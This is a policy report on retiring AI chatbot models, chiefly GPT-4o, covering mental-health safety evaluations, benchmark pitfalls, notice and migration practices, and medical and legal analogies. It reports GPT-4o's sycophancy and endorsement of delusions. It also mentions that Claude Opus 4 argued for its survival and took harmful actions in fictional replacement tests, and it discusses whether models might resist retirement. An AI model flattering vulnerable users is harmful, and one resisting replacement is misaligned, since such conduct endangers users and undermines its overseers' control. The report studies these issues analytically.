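In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was more sycophantic, meaning that its answers were geared too much toward pleasing the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update reached all users on 25 April. Two days later, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

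OpenAI had made several changes at once, such as adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used in training. It thinks the changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before the launch, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update.

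A model's popularity is therefore poor evidence that it is safe, and this includes GPT-4o's popularity with the people who fought to keep it. But the version they fought for did not include the April update, so that update alone can't justify retiring GPT-4o. The update was also a replacement that was more dangerous than the model before it.

#### Replaying conversations that went wrong

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about GPT-4o's usual behavior. The researchers obtained transcripts from 18 people who said they had experienced delusions or other psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. They selected 589 excerpts and had a range of models write the next reply after every user message. They used GPT-5.1 to judge the replies.

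| Percentage of replies in which the model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed a delusion | 18.5 | 36.7 | 32.1 | 1.2 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 35.2 | 50.0 | 47.7 | 21.1 |
| Discouraged self-harm after suicidal messages | 16.6 | 30.0 | 20.3 | 70.0 |
| Discouraged violence after violent messages | 7.2 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 51.0 |

GPT-5.4 was much safer than GPT-4o on all four measures, but newer models were not always safer. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4.1 discouraged self-harm less often than the earlier GPT-4o.

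The excerpts put GPT-4o at some disadvantage, because the researchers chose conversations in which the original model, usually GPT-4o, had behaved badly. That alone is unlikely to explain GPT-5.4's lead, because some models from other companies endorsed delusions in about 60 percent of replies, even though those companies' models had played little or no part in the original conversations. The AI judge agreed with human labels 78 percent of the time, so small differences in the table mean little. The sample of 18 people also can't represent everyone who is vulnerable.

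#### OpenAI's comparisons

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to serious mental health situations. They found that a version of GPT-5 from October 2025 gave 39 percent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 52 percent fewer in those about suicide and self-harm, and 42 percent fewer in those where the user seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot. The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time.

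These improvements could matter to many people. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users reported in eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*. OpenAI gives the same percentage for users who may be unusually attached to ChatGPT, though the two groups overlap.

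The version of GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in August met OpenAI's standard in only 27 percent of a deliberately difficult set of mental health conversations, compared with 92 percent for the October version. People who lost GPT-4o on 7 August therefore waited about eight weeks for the version that the clinicians rated highly.

The August version may still have been an improvement. OpenAI said at the time that GPT-5 gave over 25 percent fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. But the company didn't publish GPT-4o's score on the later test, and heise's *ChatGPT* says it is unclear why OpenAI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in one figure and with an older GPT-5 in the next.

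#### Allegations and findings

Moore and colleagues cite lawsuits that allege GPT-4o intensified users' delusions and suicidal thinking. One group of lawsuits, announced in November 2025, accuses ChatGPT of emotional manipulation and of acting as a "suicide coach". According to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*, OpenAI denied responsibility in a wrongful-death case about an American teenager and said that ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. These are the parties' claims, not findings about what caused a death or an illness.

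Medical records provide a little independent evidence. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* examined the records of a large American health provider for cases in which a chatbot seemed to worsen psychosis. It found a high number after GPT-4o's release, but the researchers say their design can't establish causation. More people were using chatbots by then, and doctors may have become more likely to ask about them.

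Safety is a good reason to replace GPT-4o, at least with a model as safe as GPT-5.4. OpenAI did not give this reason when it announced GPT-4o's retirement, and it promised to make ChatGPT less "overly cautious or preachy".

### Tests in which newer models did worse

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-5. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that the group sent GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. GPT-5 gave harmful content in 63 replies and GPT-4o in 52, according to Futurism. When the researchers asked for a fictional suicide note, GPT-5 wrote one and GPT-4o refused.

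A difference of 11 replies in 120 could be due to chance. The prompts also asked directly for harmful material, so they didn't test whether a model notices that someone is in trouble. GPT-5 could be worse at handling direct requests but better at noticing when someone needs help.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, used the same kind of prompts and found larger differences between successive GPT-5 models.

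| Percentage of replies with harmful content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 12 | 44 | 29 |
| Eating disorders | 18 | 58 | 54 |
| Substance abuse | 31 | 54 | 45 |

Several of these researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a competing chatbot for mental health. Ash did far better than the OpenAI models on this test, with harmful content in 0.4 percent of its replies on suicide and self-harm. But in another of the study's tests, it rarely gave direct answers even to suicide-related questions that clinicians considered very low risk. A model that avoids nearly every question will look safe on a test of harmful content but may be of little use to someone who needs information.

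The study also used the programming interface, without ChatGPT's additional safeguards. Its rates for GPT-5 were 12 to 31 percent, while the Center found harmful content in 53 percent of GPT-5's replies. When two groups get such different results for the same model, comparing models within one study is safer than comparing them across studies.

OpenAI's own figures confirm that GPT-5.1 was worse than its predecessor in some respects. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives the percentage of acceptable replies to difficult conversations. Instant models normally answer quickly, while Thinking models reason for longer before answering.

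| Percentage of acceptable replies | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 25.1 | 94.4 | 88.3 | 46.6 | 68.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8 | 98.6 | 94.5 | 81.2 | 78.5 |
| Self-harm intent | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.9 | 95.9 | 95.8 |

Between the October version and GPT-5.1 Instant, unacceptable replies about delusions, psychosis and mania about doubled, from 5.6 to 11.7 percent, and those about emotional reliance quadrupled, from 1.4 to 5.5 percent. OpenAI calls these declines in performance slight. Early, uncertain data from real users suggested slightly better replies about mental health and worse ones about emotional reliance.

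OpenAI says requests from GPT-4o's fans helped shape GPT-5.1, which it made more conversational. Making GPT-5.1 more like GPT-4o may have undone some of the safety gained in October, though OpenAI doesn't say that this was the cause.

Other independent results favor newer models. In *Between Help and Harm* (2025), the small GPT-5-nano gave fewer harmful replies than GPT-4o mini. All the models still did worst in the self-harm category.

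### Newer comparisons from 2026

Scores improved again later in the GPT-5 series, according to results OpenAI published in March 2026 from simulated multi-turn conversations. The mental health score rose from 83.2 percent with GPT-5.1 Instant to 100 percent with GPT-5.2 Instant, then slipped to 98.5 percent with GPT-5.3 Instant. On emotional reliance, the three models scored 94.5, 95.2 and 99.2 percent. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable self-harm replies when it tried GPT-5.3 Instant with real users, but said it would investigate why those results differed from its pre-release tests.

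OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety evaluations with difficult prompts. Astra scored higher on all six measures for users under 18, including self-harm and emotional reliance, and was less likely to refuse harmless requests. It also did better when the signs of danger were clear only from the conversation as a whole. These results may not apply to GPT-6 Luna, the free plan's default model, which has its own appendix in the card.

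OpenAI mostly compares each model with recent predecessors, so its figures are least useful to people who have stayed with an old one. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores from different system cards, since the tests change. For example, it first scored the August version of GPT-5 at 50.7 percent on emotional reliance, but reported 68.8 percent for the same version in the GPT-5.1 card. The software developer Simon Willison has complained that OpenAI says very little about what these tests contain.

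### How a better average can hide a regression

In Keeman and Keeman's tests, GPT-5-mini's overall score was slightly higher than GPT-4o's, but the difference was not significant. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting crises but gave worse advice, and the overall score did not show either change.

A small group can also disappear into a large one. Suppose a company tests 900 conversations about self-harm and 100 about panic attacks:

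| Safe replies | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 810 of 900 (90 percent) | 855 of 900 (95 percent) |
| Panic attacks | 95 of 100 (95 percent) | 75 of 100 (75 percent) |
| Total | 905 of 1,000 (90.5 percent) | 930 of 1,000 (93 percent) |

The total improves by 2.5 percentage points, while the number of unsafe replies about panic attacks rises from 5 to 25.

The choice of test conversations can hide a regression too. OpenAI built its difficult tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Such tests find improvements well but can miss negative flips. Suppose an old model fails 100 of 1,000 cases, and its successor fixes 90 of those but fails 60 that the old model passed. A test made up of the 100 old failures would show the 90 fixes and none of the 60 new errors.

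### Switching models in the middle of a conversation

OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT was switching sensitive conversations to "safer models". eMHIC's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Improve Handling of Sensitive Mental Health Conversations* describes these models as capable of reasoning.

Whether such a switch helps depends on the models and the subject. According to the scores in the GPT-5.1 card, moving a conversation about delusions from the August version of GPT-5 Instant to GPT-5 Thinking would have raised the rate of acceptable replies from 25 to 47 percent. After the October update, the same move would have lowered the rate for delusions from 94 to 47 percent, but raised it for self-harm intent from 89 to 96 percent. A router that sent both kinds of conversation to GPT-5 Thinking would therefore have put some people at greater risk while protecting others. OpenAI may have used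 a different version for these messages, so the figures don't prove that anyone was harmed.

The replay study is a closer test of routing, because each model took over a conversation that another had started. GPT-5.4 rarely endorsed delusions, even when the previous model had been encouraging them. But its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Routing may therefore help more if it happens early in a conversation.

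Any router will also switch many people who are not at risk. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 percent of messages, or 50 in every 100,000, show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector caught 45 of those and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, it would switch about 1,045 messages, and around 96 percent of them would be false alarms. Most of the affected users would get an unfamiliar tone and no extra protection. Some might learn to avoid mentioning that they feel low, which could make their next crisis harder to detect, but none of these tests measured that effect.

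OpenAI has also developed safety summaries, which carry information about serious risks from one conversation to the next, much like the illness-severity line in a hospital handoff. These summaries could help the current model respond well without switching to another model. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries.

### A safety test for existing users

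Before replacing a model, a company should find out whether the new one is safe for the people who already rely on the old one. A useful test would have several parts:

- The conversations should come from the old model's users, with their permission, and include many that it handled well. Otherwise the test can't find negative flips.
- Both models should run as they would in the product, with the same memories, safety filters and router. OpenAI runs many of its published tests without these extra safeguards, which is useful for judging the model but not for predicting what users will see.
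- Each conversation needs several runs and a long history. If a model misses a crisis in two of five runs, as GPT-4o did with the teenager, a single run has a 60 percent chance of missing the problem.
- Clinicians who don't know which model wrote a reply should judge a large sample. They should count unsafe advice and needless alarm as well as missed crises.
- Simulated users should react to the replies, since fixed transcripts can't show whether a model calms someone down or drives them away.
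- The company should report results separately for teenagers and for people with problems such as psychosis, self-harm, eating disorders or panic attacks.

A company would need about 430 independent conversations per model in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in unsafe replies from 5 to 10 percent. A random sample of ordinary chats won't provide that many for every group. When clinicians reviewed 600 random conversations with Ash, they found only six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash gave crisis resources in all six, but a chatbot that failed to do so in a third of such cases would still have about a 9 percent chance of getting six right in a row.

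The company should also decide in advance which results would stop a release. After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with model behavior as reasons to block a launch. Six months later it released GPT-5.1 despite the lower scores on mental health and emotional reliance, and said it would keep investigating. The release may have been defensible, since the new model did better on several other risks. If OpenAI had set a limit beforehand, people could have judged whether it was keeping its promise.

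## What AI companies promise on notice, overlap and migration

Even when a successor is safer, the change is harder for users who hear about it late, can't try both models, or lose what they built up with the old one. AI companies have rules on these points, but they wrote most of them for developers, who build software on a model through its programming interface. People who use the same model in an app usually get weaker promises or none.

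The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Service | Notice before retirement | Access to old versions | What carries over | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No set minimum; in 2026, 15 days for GPT-4o, 30 for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3 | Paying users keep some for a while; large organizations can switch some on | Chats and custom versions move to a newer model, whose tone users can adjust | No promise in OpenAI's retirement terms |
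| OpenAI for developers | 6 months; 3 months for specialized variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Fixed snapshots until shutdown; sometimes dedicated capacity afterward | Whatever the developer has stored | No promise in OpenAI's retirement terms |
| Claude app | No separate minimum | Opus 3 for paying users; no promise for other models | Advice on adapting to a new model | Kept for at least the company's lifetime |
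| Anthropic for developers | 60 days | Fixed versions until retirement; Opus 3 on request | Whatever the developer has stored | Kept for at least the company's lifetime |
| Google for developers | No set number of days; from 0 to 103 in 2026 | Fixed versions, but Google may redirect requests to a newer one | Whatever the developer has stored, though some code needs changes | No promise in Google's developer terms |
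| Character.AI | About a month before the 2025 ban on open-ended chat for under-18s | None for under-18s after the ban | Adults' accounts, characters and chats, if the sale goes through | Part of the proposed sale |

### Months for developers, weeks for app users

OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires it to move faster. It emails customers who are using the model and recommends a replacement. It also advises them to send typical requests to both models and compare the answers before switching.

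Ordinary ChatGPT users would benefit from the same comparison, but many can't make it. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, only paying users could still select the old models. CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5* describes another 2026 change in which paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months, while free users had to take the new default. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, companies and universities can turn on selected older models for a limited transition period.

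Developers can keep access to a model for more than a year after OpenAI retires it from ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and retired it from ChatGPT about four months later, on 11 March 2026, but developers can use it until 1 April 2027.

AI companies have a practical reason to treat developers differently from ChatGPT users. When a model shuts down, any software that still calls it stops working, whereas ChatGPT switches to another model and keeps the user's chats. But a user who has learned when to trust the old model may lose the benefit of that knowledge, and she can't hire anyone to test the new one for her.

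Notice given to developers doesn't necessarily reach users. A company whose companion app runs on an OpenAI model might get six months' notice of the model's retirement but not tell its own customers until the last day.

### How much notice GPT-4o's users got

| Who was using GPT-4o | Announced | Ended | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 days |
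| ChatGPT users, final retirement | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Developers using the version from ChatGPT | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| Developers using the last fixed snapshots | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

Nairametrics (2026) reports that after OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, Sam Altman assured users they would get ample notice if the company decided to retire it. They got 15 days, while OpenAI promises developers six months. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o inside their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks longer than everyone else.

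In OpenAI's defense, paying users had been able to use GPT-4o alongside newer models since August. That gave them about six months of overlap, which is generous, and they knew from the first removal that the model might not last. But OpenAI didn't give them a date until the last two weeks.

Developers got more notice but couldn't keep the model that ChatGPT users had known. Wu recounts that in March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to bring the improvements in ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o to a date-stamped model, but it never did.

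On 14 January 2027, OpenAI will retire the older snapshots, on which some users built their own copies. It gave 92 days' notice, about half of what it promises for generally available models, a category that seems to include GPT-4o. OpenAI's list of retirements gives no reason for the shorter period. Developers using the original GPT-5 got the full six months.

People who moved to the recommended successors soon had to move again. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT 26 days after GPT-4o. Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026) records that GPT-5.2 followed on 12 June, when existing conversations moved to the matching GPT-5.5 model. A user who needed several weeks to get used to GPT-5.1 might barely have done so before the next change. A guaranteed minimum lifespan for each model would solve this problem in a way that longer notice wouldn't.

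### Google's redirected requests

Google often redirects requests for deprecated models to other models instead of letting them fail. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and deprecated it 56 days later, on 8 October, when it announced that requests for the model were going to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, deprecated it on 1 December and will redirect its requests from 15 December, 63 days after its release, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

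Google can also change its plans quickly. On 18 September it limited its Gemini 2.5 models to developers who had already used them, and said the models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. Forty-five days later it announced that from 1 December it would redirect requests for two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to new models. Developers had 29 days to prepare, and needed to change some of their code to use the new models.

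Google publishes separate rules for its cloud platform. It announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access one month before that date. It also offers model names that always point to the latest stable version. A developer who uses one of these names agrees in advance to regular version changes, perhaps without the app's users knowing.

Redirecting requests to a newer model keeps an app running, which matters if someone relies on it late at night. But the switch may go unnoticed, unlike a failed request. If a companion app depends on the older model's manner, its characters could suddenly change even though the developer changed nothing. It would be safer to redirect requests only after a notice period, and to tell both developers and users which model is answering.

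### Anthropic gives less notice but keeps the weights

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises developers at least 60 days' notice. It also gives a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model, such as 9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2. These dates offer some protection against a rapid series of changes, but they apply only to platforms Anthropic runs. Partner platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock have their own schedules, so models may retire earlier or later there.

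In an older version of *Model Deprecations*, whose latest entry dates from September 2024, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice before retiring a model and guaranteed at launch that each model would stay available for at least a year. It made an exception for the first Claude models because few people still used them. By October 2025, Anthropic had cut the minimum notice to 60 days.

The company's practice changed too. It gave 189 days' notice for Claude Opus 3 in June 2025, but 76 days for the Claude Sonnet 3.5 models that August. Since December 2025, it has given 60 to 62 days' notice for every fixed-date retirement it has announced, which is at or just above the minimum.

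Over the same period, Anthropic promised more about what happens to models after retirement. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving, for at least as long as it exists, the weights of all its publicly released models and of models put to significant internal use from then on. This does not give users access to the preserved models.

Anthropic also said it would interview each model it deprecates about the model's development and use, and record any preferences about future models, though the company doesn't promise to act on them. It tried the process with Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who valued a particular model.

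Anthropic then created a standard process and published advice for users. In it, the company acknowledges that losing a model can be hard on people who value its character, and suggests trying newer models once a retirement is announced. That is sensible as long as users hear the announcement and can still use both the old and new models.

Anthropic made a larger change with Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. It said in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it would keep the model available in the Claude app for all paying users and offer it to developers on request. In its interview, Opus 3 had expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic also gave it a newsletter for weekly essays, which staff review but don't edit.

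Retirement changed less than usual for subscribers, because they could still talk to the model. But Anthropic chose Opus 3 for this treatment partly because many people, including its own staff, were fond of it, and the company did not promise to treat other models the same way. As of December 2026, it says only that it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

### The objection on the models' behalf

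Some critics argue that retirement may also wrong the models, because it ends every future conversation with a particular character and nobody knows whether models have interests that count morally. They also fear that it could give models a reason to resist being replaced. Anthropic takes both concerns seriously, though it calls the first its most speculative. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its survival when it faced replacement, and took harmful actions when the test left it no other option. Companies could train models to accept retirement, but critics doubt that this would work reliably and fear that it might only hide the resistance. Preserving the weights makes retirement easier to reverse, which weakens the critics' case without fully answering it. Whether or not retirement wrongs a model, its users may be better off with a safer successor or badly hurt by the loss. Keeping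 the model running for researchers might satisfy some of the critics without helping a user who misses it.

### Why companies retire models

#### The cost of keeping them

Anthropic says the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it offers. If so, a model with few users can still be expensive to keep. Suppose keeping an old model available costs $2 million a year even if nobody uses it. With 100,000 users, that is $20 per user each year. With 1,000 users, it is $2,000.

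Critics reply that companies can shrink the computing capacity behind a model as demand falls, so most of the remaining cost is software maintenance. Anthropic's decision to keep Opus 3 shows that it can afford at least one exception. None of the companies publishes what an old model costs to run, so outsiders can't tell how many more they could afford to keep. A company could find out what an old model is worth to users by offering it at a price that covers its cost, though this would exclude people who can't pay.

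#### Small demand

OpenAI's argument that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day is relevant to cost but provides little information about harm. Low demand means that a retirement affects fewer people, but also that the company could afford to give them individual help, such as an email, a longer overlap or a link to a counselor.

#### Safety

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe retirement as part of a move to safer and more capable models. The tests described earlier support that description for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, but not for every successor. If the old model is much more dangerous than its replacement, keeping it available through a long notice period could expose people to more harm.

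Some users object to the safety measures themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-4o's supporters found GPT-5.2 a poor match partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to detect possible health problems and discourage the kind of relationships they had with GPT-4o. Adjusting the tone cannot satisfy these users if they want back the behavior that OpenAI was trying to remove.

Users' loyalty to a model doesn't by itself prove that the model harmed them. If it did, we would have to say that doctors harmed the 38 percent of American patients who followed their doctor to a new clinic. VentureBeat describes one critic's view that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of harm, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. That may be true of some users, but a company that thinks a model has made people dependent should look for signs such as lost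 sleep and neglected friends, and publish what it finds.

### What each measure could achieve

#### Longer notice

Notice gives people time to save conversations, find other support and say goodbye. More notice would have helped the Doubao users who had 12 days to save years of messages. Notice is less helpful to people who think the successor is worse, and it doesn't help those who never see the announcement. Emailing users costs almost nothing, and OpenAI and Anthropic already email developers.

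The main expense of giving notice is running the old model until the deadline. Nobody has tested how much notice is best, and a long notice period could mean months of dread for someone very attached to the model. Sixty to ninety days would be a reasonable starting point for app users, since OpenAI has already managed 90 days for o3. Companies would still need an exception for urgent safety problems, as OpenAI has in its developer terms, and they should have to explain why each time they use it.

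#### Running both models side by side

An overlap helps with the trust reset because users can put the same question to both models and find the new one's mistakes while the old one is still available for comparison. This resembles the joint sessions that some therapists recommend before a transfer, though the evidence for those is weak.

Naito argues for a short overlap that everyone can use, instead of separate versions for countries where people are more attached. Free users are currently left out. If the cost depends mainly on how many models a company runs, letting free users send a few messages a day to a model it already keeps for subscribers might add relatively little. The company would also learn which users keep going back to that model.

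#### Legacy access

Letting people opt in to an old model indefinitely comes closest to preventing the loss, but it also has the most serious drawback because it can prolong dependence. Someone who talks to an old model for five hours a day may keep doing so for another year. Naito warns that companies may keep older models too long because they want to avoid a backlash, even when those models have known safety problems.

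A company could reduce this risk by closing the old model to new users. Google did this with Gemini 2.5 to save capacity, and Replika did something similar in 2023 by letting only existing users return to the earlier version. Nobody new becomes attached, and the old model's user base shrinks as people move on. The company could also apply its current crisis filters to the old model and regularly ask users whether they want to try the new one.

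Restoring access to an old model without a firm commitment on how long it will last can just postpone the loss. ChatGPT subscribers got GPT-4o back in August 2025 and lost it again six months later. A company that restores a model should say immediately how long the model will stay available or, if the company can't, how much notice users will get.

#### Going back after a bad update

Reversion means undoing a change after users have tried it. In the experiment with imagined updates, an option to go back reduced expected mourning over a cold companion by about a quarter. Reversion also protects against safety regressions. In April 2025, OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it still had the previous one.

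Users and developers can rely on this only if the company keeps fixed snapshots. To restore the behavior people knew, the company would also have to keep the system prompt and settings used with each snapshot.

#### Open weights

A company could publish a retired model's weights so that anyone with suitable equipment could run it. This is the only measure here that would still work if the company went bankrupt or changed its mind. It would help researchers and users attached to the model, though most of those users would probably need another firm to host it.

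Publishing a retired model's weights is also the hardest measure to reverse. The company would give away trade secrets and could no longer repair a dangerous fault or add crisis filters. Other firms could sell the model to vulnerable people without safeguards. For a model like GPT-4o, which endorsed delusions in more than a third of replies in one test, publication could do more harm than retirement. An independent foundation that hosted retired models under agreed safety rules would be a more cautious option, though someone would have to pay for it.

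### Designing a better ending

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found in forum posts that users who had chosen to end a relationship with an AI companion showed more closure than those who lost one through a company's decision. They concluded that companion apps should prepare users for a separation by making endings clear and giving users some control over them. But people who choose to leave may have been readier to do so, so giving users the option to end the relationship wouldn't necessarily produce the same closure.

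Their most practical proposals are for the companies:

- A company would assess the likely effects on users before it released a new model or safety measure. It would ask, for example, whether users would see the change as final or keep trying to undo it.
- Old and new models would run in parallel, or features would disappear gradually.
- In a "sunset mode", the companion itself would mention the coming change during conversations.
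- Users could export a meaningful record of the relationship in an open, readable format.
- The company would employ specialists in grief and mental health on its product teams, instead of consulting them after something had gone wrong.
- It would tell people from the start that the companion could change or end.

A sunset mode could reach users who ignore official notices, but it could also frighten people or make them feel guilty if the companion seemed to be pleading for its life. A company would need to check what the model said, especially to people in distress, and make sure it never used the deadline to sell a subscription.

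The researchers also drew mock-ups of a companion designed to be temporary. It appears as a cloud because people expect clouds to form and disappear. When a user makes progress, such as contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app invites them to consider ending the relationship. It reviews what they have practiced and suggests sending a message to someone they know. Role-play has its own clearly labeled mode with a visible exit button, to discourage users from getting attached to a fictional character.

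These designs address dependence more directly than longer notice does. But the researchers have not tested them with users, and recognize that some people turn to an AI companion because they have no safe or accepting human company. An isolated teenager who is invited to give up the chatbot after contacting a friend might feel punished for making progress. A trial should therefore compare the designs with an ordinary notice, and measure loneliness and contact with other people for several months afterward.

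The proposals also conflict with some companies' attempts to soften a retirement. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want endings to be unambiguous, because users who think a loss is reversible can get stuck trying to undo it. Anthropic's hope of bringing old models back, however well meant, could leave some people waiting for years. Anthropic could keep the weights and still be clear by telling users when the model will be retired, that it has no plan to bring the model back, and that it will email them if that changes.

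## Duties to patients and to users when a service ends

AI companies can shorten most of their notice periods whenever they choose, as Anthropic did when it cut its minimum for developers from six months to 60 days. But when doctors or therapists stop treating a patient, professional codes and sometimes the law require them to warn her and help her find care elsewhere. AI users have fewer protections, and those they have come from laws written for several different purposes.

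### What a departing doctor owes

The American Medical Association (AMA) treats continuity of care as part of a doctor's fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. Under the AMA's *Terminating a Patient-Physician Relationship* (2022), a doctor who withdraws from a case must tell the patient early enough for her to find another doctor, though the code doesn't specify a number of days. The doctor must also help transfer her care when appropriate. At the start of the relationship, the doctor should warn the patient of anything likely to interrupt it.

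The Texas Administrative Code's *Physician Responsibilities when Leaving a Practice* requires a departing doctor to write to or email every patient seen in the past two years, and to post a notice in the office and on the practice's website at least 30 days ahead. The notice must give the date, explain how to obtain or transfer records, and, if applicable, say where the doctor is going and who will take over the records. The practice must supply a list of patients, and colleagues may not interfere. TMLT's *TMB rules for physicians who retire, close, or leave a practice* still included the 30-day rule in March 2026.

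Some doctors are exempt, including radiologists, temporary doctors who stayed less than six months, and those who treated the patient only in a hospital or emergency room. Most have no ongoing relationship with the patient. A similar rule could distinguish someone who once asked a chatbot for a recipe from someone who talks to it every evening.

According to the Texas Medical Board's *Patient information and medical records*, a Texas doctor who ends the relationship with a patient must continue care for a reasonable period while the patient looks for another doctor, and must keep the patient's records for at least seven years after the last treatment. HCMS's *Patient-Physician Relationship* explains that ending care without reasonable notice counts as patient abandonment in Texas.

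These duties vary between countries. In Germany, Monsees and Westphal found no rule on when general practitioners have to tell patients they are leaving, and a doctor can give up the license to practice at the end of any quarter. But German doctors must keep records for ten years, even after retiring, and provide them to the patient or, with the patient's consent, to another doctor.

The Texas rule doesn't require anyone to arrange a new doctor for patients. That is a serious omission, because patients seem to keep up their use of care best where someone does this, as in Denmark and Sweden.

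### Therapists and abandonment

Therapists have similar duties under the ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA). *Termination and Abandonment* (Barnett and Coffman, 2015) distinguishes termination, a planned process for ending treatment, from abandonment, when treatment stops without that process. A therapist can also abandon a client during treatment by being unreachable in a crisis without having arranged cover.

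The code requires therapists to plan for their own illness, retirement or death, and to make sure their employment contracts provide for clients if the job ends. They should discuss these arrangements with clients from the start. The APA was still revising the code in August 2026, according to its *Ethics Committee Presents*, so the details may change.

Therapists can end therapy without the client's permission, and they must end it if it isn't helping or is likely to do harm, even if the client wants to continue. They still have to discuss the ending and make any necessary referrals, unless the client or someone close to the client has threatened them. By that standard, the dangers of GPT-4o were a good reason to retire it, but OpenAI still had to prepare its users.

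A clinician who abandons a patient can also be liable in court. Barnett and Coffman cite *Capps v. Valk*, a 1962 Kansas case, which established that a professional who leaves without giving the patient notice and a chance to find someone else may be held responsible for the consequences. A patient who sues normally has to show that the gap in care injured her, which would be hard if her only injury was grief.

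### China requires notice but sets no minimum

China's interim measures on human-like AI interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't involve such interaction.

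Under Article 20, a provider that stops offering a covered service has to tell users in advance or, if it can't, publish a notice promptly. The full text, as translated by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), sets no minimum notice period and doesn't require a successor, a refund or help with moving to another service. The 12 days that Doubao's users got would probably satisfy Article 20.

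The December 2025 draft by China's internet regulator, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), also called for measures such as advance notice when a company took related functions offline. The final article mentions only stopping the service. Removing every companion character from a general chatbot probably still counts as stopping the service, since the characters are the service that the law regulates, but replacing the model behind them probably doesn't.

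The final text improves on the draft by letting users copy their chat histories (Article 16). The draft only let users delete them. But the article doesn't specify a format or require a bulk export, so a company might comply by making people select messages one at a time. The article also bars providers from giving users' interaction data to third parties without clear consent, unless another law allows it. A sale like Character.AI's, in which adults' chats move to the buyer by default, would be harder under that rule.

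Two other articles come closer to regulating a version swap. Article 10 requires providers to set safety requirements for every stage of a service, including upgrades and termination. Article 22 requires them to file a safety assessment when new technology significantly changes the service. The assessment must cover how the provider recognizes people in crisis and handles complaints, and how long people use the service. It doesn't specifically have to cover how existing users will cope with the change.

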